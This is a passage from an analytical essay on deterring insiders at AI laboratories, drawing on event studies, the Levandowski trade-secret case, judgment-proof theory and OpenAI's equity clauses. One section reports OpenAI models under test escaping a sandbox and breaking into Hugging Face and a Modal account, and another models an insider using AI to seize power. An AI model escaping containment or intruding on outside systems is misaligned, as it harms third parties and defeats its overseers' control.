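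So the formal power to dismiss a chief executive survived, and public officials now have promises they can enforce. But the new structure doesn't stop employees from leaving together, so the practical obstacle to using that power remains. ABC7 News noted that Bret Taylor chairs both the company's board and the foundation that supervises it. This overlap makes the supervision less independent than the structure suggests. The sums at risk have also grown. Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024, told the court that his stake was worth about $7 billion.

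### What investors and customers punish

If directors cannot discipline a leader, customers and investors might do so by taking their money elsewhere. Economists have tested how strongly they react by watching share prices when news of misconduct breaks. The method, called an event study, compares a share's actual return with the return that the wider market's movement would predict:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M).

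R is the share's return that day and M is the market's. The researcher uses the share's earlier returns to estimate α, its usual drift, and β, how strongly it moves with the market. If α is zero, β is one, and a share falls 3.6% on a day when the market falls 1%, the abnormal return is −2.6%. Part of that abnormal fall reflects the fine and any compensation the firm must pay. Economists treat the rest as reputational loss, the future profit that investors expect the firm to lose because people will trade with it less or on worse terms.

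Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, applied this method to British firms. Britain was suitable because its financial regulators at the time announced a case only once, at the end, together with the penalty. In the United States, news of an investigation tends to leak out over years, which makes the share-price reaction harder to measure. From 341 enforcement cases between 2001 and 2011, the researchers kept the 40 that involved listed companies and had no earlier leaks or other news that might have moved the price.

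In 26 of these cases the firms had wronged their own customers or investors, for example by mis-selling financial products. Their shares fell by an average of 2.62%, after adjusting for market movements, over the three days around the announcement. In the other 14 cases the firms had harmed outsiders, as when a bank harms the public by neglecting its checks on money laundering. Their shares rose by an average of 0.24% on the same measure, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across the whole sample, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines.

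Fourteen cases are a small sample, and half of them concerned failures to report transactions to the regulator, which investors may have regarded as paperwork. These cases alone are weak evidence that markets ignore harm to strangers.

Pollution is a better test, because the harm is real and the victims often have no dealings with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' shares fall by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. According to the asset manager Mirova's summary, published under the same title, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, with fines found for 148 of them, and measured share prices over two days around the first press report. First reports of an allegation cut share values by 1.69% on average, less than the legal costs, which averaged 2.26% of the firm's market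 value where penalty data were available. Share losses varied with the size of the eventual fine or damage award, not with the type of harm.

Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, re-examined the original data and reached the same result. They then repeated the analysis on more recent violations and again found no significant reputational penalty on average. Wehrly also worked on the original paper, so the check is not fully independent, but it suggests that the finding did not depend on attitudes in the 1980s and 1990s.

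For fraud, by contrast, Karpoff and Lott found in 1993 that fines and other legal costs accounted for only 5.5% of the fall in share value, according to the University of Washington. The rest came from lost sales and higher costs. A defrauded customer stops buying because he expects the firm to cheat him again, whereas someone living downstream of a polluting factory may be just as angry but was never its customer.

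Armour and colleagues concluded in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties where the victims are outsiders. Heavier penalties might also strengthen reputational sanctions. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that legal penalties affect reputational ones because observers judge a wrongdoer partly by the legal penalty he could expect. Breaking a rule despite a severe penalty reveals more about the wrongdoer than ignoring a trivial one.

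The studies suggest that an AI laboratory's customers would punish it if an engineer sold their confidential data. They would have much less reason to punish it if its chief executive used a model against political opponents, unless they feared becoming targets themselves. Share-price losses are also spread across all shareholders, so a leader loses only through his own holding unless the board penalizes him in some other way.

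### A dropped pledge and a break-in

Two events in 2026 give a rough idea of how AI customers behave. In February, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, which had in effect been a promise to punish itself by falling behind its competitors. The pledge mostly protected members of the public, who pay Anthropic nothing for their safety. A company that buys Anthropic's coding tools loses nothing directly when Anthropic trains models faster, and may get a better tool sooner.

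The harm was more concrete in July, when OpenAI models undergoing an internal test broke out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's employees did not know for several days, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the models had also got into a customer's account at the cloud platform Modal.

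The break-in shows how customers respond when a laboratory loses control of its own models and outsiders are harmed, though it was not an insider's breach, because no employee ordered it. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a complete record of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

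Other companies did not visibly shun OpenAI either. Within a week of its admission, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and others had signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban openly downloadable models, and OpenAI added its name after publication. The breach added to a wider argument about safety, in which Anthropic's chief executive had by September called for laboratories to slow down together.

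The table shows quarterly revenue around both events. The first two quarters' figures are calculated backwards from growth rates reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian report on the same results.

| Event in 2026 | Earlier quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge (February) | January to March: about $4.7 billion | April to June: about $11.5 billion |
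| OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face (July) | April to June: just under $7 billion | July to September: $10 billion |

Revenue rose sharply within each row, so customers did not leave either company in large numbers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI's paying ChatGPT customers increased slightly, to about 100 million. The two rows should not be compared with each other, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales.

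OpenAI's revenue cannot show that the damage to its reputation lost it no business. Over the same months, OpenAI released new models, cut prices and sold more AI agents, and any of these could have hidden the loss of customers the breach frightened away. Without that loss, revenue might have reached $11 billion. Businesses that had committed to a year's service could not easily leave in July. The models' abilities may also have impressed some buyers.

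The later figures are inconclusive. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). This weakness could be a delayed reaction to the breach, but it could equally reflect competition from Anthropic or the cheaper model that OpenAI introduced in October. The timing does not fit a customer backlash well. A yearly rate of $50 billion is about $4.2 billion a month, well above the third quarter's monthly average of $3.3 billion, so sales were apparently still rising in the weeks after the news broke.

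The revenue reports are also too unreliable for anyone to detect a modest effect in them. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, while the company told investors that month that the figure was about $50 billion. If the breach had cost OpenAI 3% of its sales, the loss would be about $1.5 billion a year, far less than the roughly $20 billion gap between the two figures.

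An event study would do better, but it needs daily share prices, and neither company was publicly traded when these events happened. Anthropic planned to list in November 2026, while OpenAI postponed its listing until 2027. Once the shares trade, researchers can test whether investors in AI laboratories care more about harm to strangers than investors in banks and polluters did.

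## Anthony Levandowski and Google: damages an insider cannot pay

A court can order an insider to pay far more for a breach than he would lose from a fall in his firm's share price, but it can collect only what he owns. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who took files from Google's self-driving car project, came to owe Google about $179 million, more than he owned. A judge also sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but he served none of it.

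### The files and the lawsuits

Levandowski worked at Google from 2007 and helped found its self-driving car project in about 2009. He led the team that developed the project's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. His contracts required him to keep Google's technical information secret and not to compete with the company. He broke these promises while still working there, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which takes its facts from an arbitration award. He formed companies, including one called Otto, that used Google's confidential information, and in autumn 2015 he began secret talks with Uber about a partnership.

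Prosecutors alleged that in the months before he left Google, Levandowski downloaded circuit-board schematics, instructions for testing lidar and many other files (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets*, 2019). Gizmodo puts the total at 14,000 files. He resigned without notice on 27 January 2016. On 11 April Uber agreed to buy Otto and signed an indemnification agreement to pay certain legal claims against him.

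Google began arbitration against Levandowski on 28 October 2016, and Waymo, the company that Google's car project had become, sued Uber on 23 February 2017, according to the recitals of the *Settlement Agreement* (2022) that ended the dispute. Uber fired Levandowski in 2017, Business Insider reported. In February 2018, on the fifth day of testimony, Uber settled by giving Waymo a 0.34% stake in Uber, worth $245 million, according to ITPro's *Uber vs Waymo*. Uber still denied having used any of Waymo's trade secrets.

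In December 2019 the arbitrators found that Levandowski had competed unfairly and breached his contracts and his duty of loyalty, as Paresh Dave reported for Reuters. Most of the award was a $120 million bonus that Google had paid him, and interest and lawyers' fees raised the total to about $180 million, according to Bloomberg News (2022). On 4 March 2020 a San Francisco court confirmed the award and entered judgment for $179,047,998.64. Levandowski filed for bankruptcy within hours, listing assets of $50 million to $100 million, which would have covered only 28% to 56% of the judgment.

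The criminal case grew out of Waymo's civil suit against Uber. The judge, William Alsup, took the unusual step of recommending a criminal investigation, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. In August 2019 a grand jury indicted Levandowski on 33 counts, each carrying up to ten years in prison. He pleaded guilty to one, which concerned a document tracking the car project's progress, and admitted that he meant to use the document to benefit himself and Uber. He accepted that this theft had cost Google up to $1.5 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

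Transport Topics' *Anthony Levandowski Sentenced to 18 Months in Prison* reports that prosecutors asked for 27 months in prison and Levandowski asked for home confinement. On 4 August 2020 Alsup gave him 18 months, a $95,000 fine and an order to pay Waymo $756,499.22 in restitution. Alsup called the offense "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen" but postponed the start of the sentence because of COVID-19. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before the sentence had begun. Levandowski's lawyers filed the pardon minutes before he was due to appear in front of Alsup again.

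### What he paid in the end

The pardon left the debt to Google in place. In July 2020 Levandowski had sued Uber to make it honour the indemnity, and Uber had filed counterclaims, including one for fraud. Levandowski, Uber and Google settled on 10 February 2022, four days before trial was due to start.

Keller Benvenutti Kim's *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)* (2022), filed for Levandowski to get the deal approved, sets out the terms. Uber would pay Google directly, an amount that the court sealed. The Star's *Uber settles Waymo litigation in saga that Drew in Thiel, Trump* (2022) describes that amount as a "substantial portion" of the $120 million. Uber would also put $2 million into the bankruptcy estate. Levandowski guaranteed that Google would receive a further $25 million to $30 million, mostly from the sale of his assets, and bankruptcy would not release him from that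 guarantee. The judge approved his bankruptcy plan on 21 April 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Uber Engineer Wins Approval of Bankruptcy Plan, Google Deal* (2022).

| Sanction | What the courts ordered | What fell on Levandowski |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to Google | $179 million | $25 million to $30 million |
| Prison | 18 months | None |
| Fine and restitution | About $0.85 million | At most $0.85 million |

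His own share came to between 14% and 17% of the judgment, though tax may raise the cost to him. In 2023 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California threw out a ruling that Uber's payment was not taxable income for him. In 2025 the bankruptcy court decided that the payment was taxable income because it had paid off his debt, but left the size of his tax bill for later. The court also observed that he had kept the benefit of pay he had wrongfully obtained from Google.

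Levandowski had moved some of his money where creditors could not easily reach it. In December 2016, less than two months after Google began arbitration, he set up a charitable trust and transferred $7 million to it. The settlement reversed those transfers. Uber alleged that he had sheltered more than $66 million in entities belonging to family and friends, according to FreightWaves' *Uber, judge skeptical of Levandowski’s tactics to protect wealth from creditors*. Uber had an interest in making that claim, but the bankruptcy judge, Hannah Blumenstiel, was also suspicious and viewed many of his transactions before the filing with "an incredibly jaundiced eye", the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. The deterrent effect of damages depends on how much of an insider's wealth a court can reach, and an insider who sees a lawsuit coming has time to reduce that amount.

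### Why a larger judgment would not deter more

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), the standard economic account of this problem, models accidents rather than theft. A person chooses how much to spend on care, x. Spending more lowers p(x), the chance of an accident that does harm h to someone else. The best level of care minimizes the total cost to society, x + p(x) × h.

If the law makes the person pay for all the harm he does, and he can afford to, then society's costs are also his own and he chooses the best level of care. But suppose that his assets, w, are less than h. An accident then costs him only w, so he minimises

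x + p(x) × w.

He would minimise the same thing if the accident caused only w in harm. Shavell's example is a person with $30,000, who treats a possible liability of $100,000 as though it were $30,000. Someone with few enough assets takes no care.

The gap is much wider for an insider who handles something dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer owns $20 million and a leak of the model she works on would do $10 billion of harm. A safer way of working would cut the chance of a leak from 2% to 1% but cost her $300,000 in lost bonuses. It would spare other people an expected $100 million of harm, but it would save her only $200,000 in expected damages, which is 1% of the $20 million she owns, so she carries on as before.

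She would choose differently under a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they took too little care. The safer method would then free her from liability, removing a 2% chance of losing $20 million. That is worth $400,000 to her, more than the $300,000 the method costs. Shavell finds in general that the problem is milder under negligence but doesn't disappear. If she owned only $10 million, she would skip the precaution under either rule.

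For deliberate theft, let p again mean the chance of being caught, as in the deterrence formula. The most that a thief can expect to pay is

p × w, whenever w is less than h.

If an insider can pay $20 million (w), the theft causes $10 billion in harm (h) and the probability of catching the insider is 0.5 (p), the expected payment is at most $10 million, or 0.1% of the harm. Raising the court's award to $100 billion would not change the expected payment, and catching every thief would raise it only to $20 million.

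That percentage understates how well damages deter theft, because a thief weighs them against his own gain, not the harm to others. Damages still fail to deter him once a buyer offers more than $10 million. Even without such an offer, a careless insider will neglect a minor precaution if nearly all of the harm would fall on other people.

High pay does not guarantee that an insider can cover damages. Google paid Levandowski about $134 million in salary and bonuses, and he still could not cover the judgment. Uber's indemnity may have weakened the threat of a lawsuit further, since an insider who expects his next employer to pay has little reason to fear one. However, he took the files before Uber signed the indemnity, so it is hard to say how much protection he expected.

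### Prison and the remedies short of it

When a person has too little wealth for damages to deter him, the usual inference is that the sanction has to take something other than money. Prison takes liberty, which even a bankrupt person has. Shavell accepts that fear of prison could induce care where fear of losing assets does not, but he notes that criminal sanctions are costly for society to impose. A fine only transfers money, whereas prison requires guards and buildings and takes years of the prisoner's working life. It therefore makes sense to take money first and use prison only for the deterrence that money cannot provide.

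Private parties can also impose non-monetary sanctions, such as dismissal and disgrace, but disgrace did not end Levandowski's career. By September 2026 he was working for Atoms, the company of Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick. Uber had invested $100 million in Atoms, even though it had accused Levandowski of fraud in court. Popa (2026), in *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski*, reports that the Financial Times said Atoms was building robotaxi technology under him, though Atoms denied that it was entering that market. A diamond dealer with his record would have found it much harder to get credit.

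Shavell also considers several remedies other than prison, including admitting people to a risky activity only if they own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such a rule can help because it keeps out people with the least to lose, who would take the least care. But it also keeps out poorer people whose work would do more good than harm, so the best minimum is always lower than the possible harm. In a laboratory, this rule would exclude most contractors and junior administrators but admit an engineer as rich as Levandowski.

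Compulsory insurance makes people with few assets pay for more of the risk they create. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, she expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes her buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. If the insurer can see how careful she is and adjusts the premium, she also has more reason to be careful, because lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves her $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance.

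If the insurer cannot see how careful a policyholder is, insurance weakens her incentive to take care, because she pays the same premium whatever she does and the insurer pays for the accident. Paying the premium weakens that incentive further by leaving her with less to lose. An insurer can check whether a laboratory has installed an alarm, but it can hardly observe whether an engineer is planning to copy the weights. Cover for deliberate theft would also protect the thief, and Shavell notes that courts may refuse to enforce insurance for conduct that offends public policy.

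The law can also make employers liable for what their staff do. According to Shavell, this reduces risk if the employer has assets at stake and can control the person who might do the harm. A laboratory fits that description better than an insurer because it decides who can access the weights and can monitor that access. If it had to compensate strangers harmed by a stolen model, it would have a stronger reason to spend on insider controls, although its assets are limited too.

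Waymo's suit against Uber rested on a related idea, that whoever benefits from stolen secrets should be liable. It brought Waymo $245 million in shares within a year, far more than Levandowski ever committed to pay Google. The risk of similar liability gives any American laboratory a reason to check what new recruits bring with them. It would do little to deter a foreign buyer that American courts cannot reach. Employer liability also does not discipline a chief executive who controls the employer, except by lowering the value of his shares.

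### When no later punishment will work

A head of state can cancel a prison sentence, but not damages owed to a private company. Bloomberg News reports that the investor Peter Thiel was among those who supported Levandowski's pardon. One pardon is weak evidence of how often this will happen, but an insider with powerful friends may reasonably expect a lighter punishment than the law prescribes. One who steals or sabotages on a president's behalf could expect to escape federal punishment altogether. Levandowski's pardon could not release him from his debt to Google. Only Google could forgive that debt, and it forgave part of it in the settlement.

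A private debt still needs a working court to enforce it, however, and an insider might hope to control the courts as well. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's scenario, in which a few people use AI to seize power, is the extreme case. Suppose such an attempt succeeds with probability s. If it succeeds, the insider gains G and nobody can punish him. If it fails, he faces the ordinary risk of punishment, p × S. The attempt is worth making, for someone who cares only about his own gains and losses, when

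s × G > (1 − s) × p × S.

Suppose he values his freedom and everything he owns at $1 billion, and the state punishes nine out of ten failed attempts. The table shows how the threat shrinks as his confidence grows.

| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Expected sanction | Value of power above which he tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $810 million | $8.1 billion |
| 50% | $450 million | $900 million |
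| 90% | $90 million | $100 million |

At a 90% chance of success, doubling the penalty raises the last figure only from $100 million to $200 million. Security that cuts his chance of success to 10% raises it to $8.1 billion with the same penalty. Prevention therefore blocks some attempts and also restores the deterrent effect of punishment, because an insider who expects to fail also expects the courts to still be there to punish him.

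Someone who escapes punishment while in power may face it after losing power. Augusto Pinochet took power in Chile in 1973, and British police arrested him in 1998, eight years after he left the presidency. He died in 2006 without a conviction. Punishment that remote and uncertain probably did little to deter him in 1973.

Even the ordinary courts may be too slow to deter an insider who expects AI to change the world quickly. Alsup sentenced Levandowski four and a half years after he left Google. If an insider believes that each year brings a 30% chance of an upheaval that would make any sentence meaningless, he will give a punishment four and a half years away only about a fifth of its full weight.

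Lowering the chance of success does not make the threat effective again against someone who is ready to die or who believes the world is about to end anyway. Only limiting his access or physically restraining him can stop him, as with an employee acting from conviction.

All of this favours rules that require precautions in advance. Shavell lists direct safety regulation among his remedies, and it works the same way on rich and poor, since a rule that two people must open the weights together does not depend on what either of them owns. Its value is limited by how well the regulator understands the risks, which is a serious limit when the technology changes quickly.

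Most insiders fear prison and have no ambition to rule. Levandowski seems to have wanted money and a company of his own, and a more certain prison sentence might well have deterred him. Being able to deter such people is useful even against a leader who cannot be deterred himself. If lifting the limit on copying takes two administrators, the leader has to recruit people who would gain far less than he would if the attempt succeeded and could go to prison with him if it failed.

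## OpenAI's vested equity clause: deferred pay as a bond on employees

Google could collect only part of what Levandowski owed because it had already paid him and he had time to move the money. An employer can avoid that problem by holding back some of an employee's pay and releasing it only if she follows the rules. AI laboratories already pay their staff largely in shares that take years to earn and can be hard to sell. In May 2024 leaked documents showed that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of such shares, though its aim was to stop them criticising the company rather than to protect its models.

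### What departing staff had to sign

An employee's shares vest when she has worked long enough to keep them even if she leaves. If she leaves sooner, she forfeits them. Technology workers generally regard vested shares as earned pay that an employer can't take back, just like last year's salary.

OpenAI's exit papers broke with that custom. On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that the papers forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives (reproduced in Willison 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

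Five days later Vox (2024) published some of the documents. A termination letter gave the employee 60 days to sign away any legal claims or lose her vested units. In two cases the papers expired after only seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. When one former employee held out, the company stopped threatening to cancel his shares and warned instead that it would exclude him from future share sales. OpenAI was not publicly traded, so employees depended on sales that the company organised, and shares they could not sell were worth little to them.

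OpenAI had reserved even wider powers in the founding documents of the company that held its employees' equity. If it dismissed someone, it could reduce their vested equity to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". Altman signed those documents in April 2023. In his apology on 18 May 2024, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works for Anthropic, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew.

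OpenAI retreated on 23 May, telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the company had made the same promise in return, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI would also stop enforcing non-solicitation clauses, which typically restrict former employees from recruiting their old colleagues. The company was vaguer about share sales. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect that to change.

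According to Vox, most departing employees gave in, so the threat had worked without OpenAI ever carrying it out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and later said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. In June 2024 he joined a group of whistleblowers who complained publicly about the agreements, among other things, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts.

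### Hostages, entrance fees and delayed pay

In economics, a hostage is something of value that a party forfeits if it breaks its promise. Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983) analyses how hostages can make promises between trading partners believable, especially when one partner has made an investment that it cannot easily reverse. A laboratory is in that position once it has shown an engineer how its models work, because she keeps that knowledge even after the laboratory cancels her login. Williamson's *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) argues more generally that contracting parties govern their relations mainly through private arrangements rather than through the courts.

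The best hostage is worth a lot to the person who gives it and little to the person who holds it. Williamson's example is a besieged king who must hand over one of his two daughters and sends the uglier one, because her captors will be less tempted to keep her. Company shares make a poor hostage by this standard, because canceling one employee's shares leaves every other shareholder with a larger part of the business.

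Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, considered how a government can deter officials from taking bribes. It can pay them so well that they would lose more by being dismissed than they would gain from a bribe, and recover the cost by charging an entrance fee for the job. The fee works as a bond, which officials earn back through their wages unless they are dismissed for corruption.

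Edward Lazear showed in 1979 that an employer can create a similar bond without charging a fee. Kesselman explains that the employer pays workers less than they produce when they are young and more when they are older, which gives them a reason to stay and work hard. The young worker in effect lends the firm part of her wages and gets it back only if she keeps her job. Balan notes that the theory applies where firms find it costly to monitor their staff, as a laboratory does when it tries to work out whether an engineer opened a file to fix a bug or to copy it.

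### How large the bond must be

In the deterrence formula, the bond, B, takes the place of the sanction. If an insider keeps her gain, G, even when the laboratory catches her, the bond deters her only when it exceeds that gain divided by p, the chance of being caught:

B > G/p.

Suppose a buyer offers $30 million for a copy of a model and the laboratory catches three thieves in ten. To deter the theft, the bond must exceed $100 million. The threat of losing $6 million of unvested shares would deter an engineer only from thefts that paid her up to $1.8 million. If a court could also make her give back the $30 million whenever the laboratory caught her, the bond would still have to exceed $70 million.

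The same $6 million deters public criticism far more effectively. Everybody can see who wrote a critical article, so p is close to one, and the threat deters anyone who values speaking out at less than $6 million, which includes most people. OpenAI's success in silencing most of its former staff is therefore weak evidence that equity would stop a thief, who expects nobody to notice.

A laboratory can also raise p, the chance of catching a thief. If it caught nine thieves in ten, the $6 million grant would deter gains of up to $5.4 million, and the bond needed against the $30 million offer would fall to about $33 million. However, *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) shows that in the simplest economic model, a firm should spend nothing on monitoring its workers and demand an enormous bond instead. Real firms do almost the reverse. Hardly any employer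 asked new staff for a deposit, but many monitored them. Bank of America, for instance, used 20 people and about $1 million a year to monitor 3,500 employees in its credit card division.

Dickens and colleagues consider several reasons for this. Workers may not have the money, but then we would expect firms to take whatever their workers could afford, and few do. American courts also refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that exceeds the harm done, which rules out a large bond against petty theft. This rule matters less for a frontier model, because its theft could easily cost the laboratory more than $100 million.

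Dickens and colleagues find it most plausible that people think harsh private punishments are unfair. Managers hesitate to impose them, and honest workers resent an employer who demands a bond because they see it as a sign of distrust. A laboratory that antagonised its researchers this way could lose more from their departure than it saved by preventing theft.

### When the employer wants to keep the hostage

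An employer that holds a bond also has a reason to accuse an honest worker, because it can then keep her money. One proposed remedy is to give forfeited bonds to charity. Dickens and colleagues reply that the employer could still threaten to give the bond away unless the worker accepted lower pay or worse conditions. They ask whether a reader would hand them $10,000 that they could not keep but could give to charity.

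OpenAI's conduct shows why a reader might doubt that reputation stops employers from abusing deferred pay. The company wanted departing employees to stay silent, and it could get that by threatening their vested equity without taking any shares. Concern for its reputation did eventually restrain it, within a week of the first Vox report. But Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019. For years, new recruits had little chance of learning about the threat because those who had signed could not mention the agreement. Diamond dealers, by contrast, can avoid a cheat, but only because the trade spreads the news about him.

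Workers will want extra pay for the risk that their employer seizes the bond unfairly. If an engineer posts a $100 million bond and sees a 2% chance of unfair seizure each year, she expects to lose $2 million a year. She would want at least that much in extra pay, and more if she is risk-averse.

Unfair seizure also endangers the insider controls themselves. Suppose a chief executive orders an engineer to lift the limit on copying data. If she refuses and he dismisses her, she loses her unvested shares, so the bond meant to keep her honest gives her a reason to obey him. A safer contract would list the breaches that lead to forfeiture, such as copying weights or disabling logs, and let an outside arbitrator decide whether one had occurred. It would also protect employees who refused an improper order or reported one to the authorities. The company could still threaten to bring a false case,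 but employees would have less to fear because the arbitrator would decide the outcome.

### How the bond weakened in 2025 and 2026

Competition for staff has led laboratories to release shares sooner. At most start-ups, new employees wait a year before the first quarter of their grant vests, a period known as a cliff. OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was abolishing it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). xAI had made a similar change that summer. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it wanted new employees to take risks without worrying about being dismissed before they received any equity. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) attributes the change to competition for scarce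 engineers.

Abolishing the cliff reduces the bond only modestly. On the day before her first anniversary, an employee with a $6 million grant vesting evenly over four years now has about $4.5 million at risk, instead of the full $6 million. After that, the two schedules are much the same. Ordinary vesting removes far more of the bond, as the table shows for a laboratory that catches three thieves in ten and makes no further grants.

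| Years worked | Shares still at risk | Largest gain they deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.0 million | $1.80 million |
| 1 | $4.5 million | $1.35 million |
| 2 | $3.0 million | $0.90 million |
| 3 | $1.5 million | $0.45 million |
| 4 | Nothing | Nothing |

Lazear's scheme withholds much of the reward until late in a career, whereas under this one the employee has less to lose with each passing year, just as she is probably gaining access to more sensitive systems. Laboratories can add to the bond with new grants, as many technology firms do every year.

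New grants do little to deter theft by an employee who has already decided to leave, because she will forfeit her unvested shares by resigning whether or not she takes any files. According to prosecutors, Levandowski downloaded Google's files in the months before he resigned. Pay can deter such an employee only if the company can still cancel or recover it after she leaves. OpenAI's clause on vested equity gave the company that power. OpenAI was right to drop a clause that it had used against critics, but a narrower version that applied only to proven theft would deter a departing thief better than any unvested grant.

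Share sales make such a clause harder to enforce. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. An employer can cancel an employee's shares by changing its own records, but it has to sue to recover cash from shares she has already sold. An employee who already has $20 million may also care less about losing another $6 million, though a court could also collect more from her.

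The planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would further weaken the companies' hold on employees. Employees of a newly listed company usually have to wait some months, after which they can sell vested shares on the exchange without their employer's permission. OpenAI could then no longer pressure people by threatening to exclude them from share sales.

Competitors can also compensate recruits for the shares they forfeit. If a rival laboratory covers $5 million of an engineer's $6 million in forfeited shares, she loses only $1 million by leaving. At the same rate of detection, forfeiture then deters only thefts that would gain her up to $300,000. A rival would probably not make such an offer to a known thief, but an engineer who resigns before anyone discovers her theft looks like any other recruit.

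### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Some employees give up their shares without compensation. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he feared that AI could end humanity. Mills reported that he left with no shares, because he had worked there for four months and Anthropic's shares vest only after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Forfeiting the shares made his warning more believable, because nobody could accuse him of trying to raise their price.

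In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman illustrates the employer's difficulty with a story from twelfth-century England. King Stephen held the son of a nobleman, John Marshal, as a guarantee that John would surrender a castle, but John prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had another son and could father more. Friedman says Stephen overestimated the value of his hostage. Stephen also could not bring himself to carry out the threat, and the boy survived.

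A laboratory could make the same mistake with an employee acting from conviction. Coxon's case is only modest evidence of how often this happens. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he did not give up everything. The value of the Anthropic shares he lost is not public. Employees who quietly stay until their shares vest do not appear in the news. Mills notes that others who resigned over safety left after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

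Coxon stole nothing, and he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. If a bond had kept him in his job, it would not have protected any models, and the public would not have heard his warning.

### What the law allows

California generally forbids employers to take back wages that staff have earned, and vested shares may count as wages. But in *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state's supreme court allowed a company to keep the restricted shares of an employee who had resigned before they vested. A clause that cancelled the vested shares of anyone who joined a competitor would be vulnerable under California's rule against non-compete agreements.

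Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, is more permissive. In *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), its supreme court let a partnership withhold payments from former partners who had joined competitors, without asking whether the restriction was reasonable. Later that year, in *LKQ v. Rutledge*, the court applied the same rule to a corporation's share awards. A laboratory might choose Delaware law for its contracts, but a California court could decline to apply it to someone who works in San Francisco.

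Neither state's law lets an employer use shares to silence every kind of complaint. Federal rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. These protections cover reports to officials more clearly than posts on social media.

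### Bankers' bonuses in Britain

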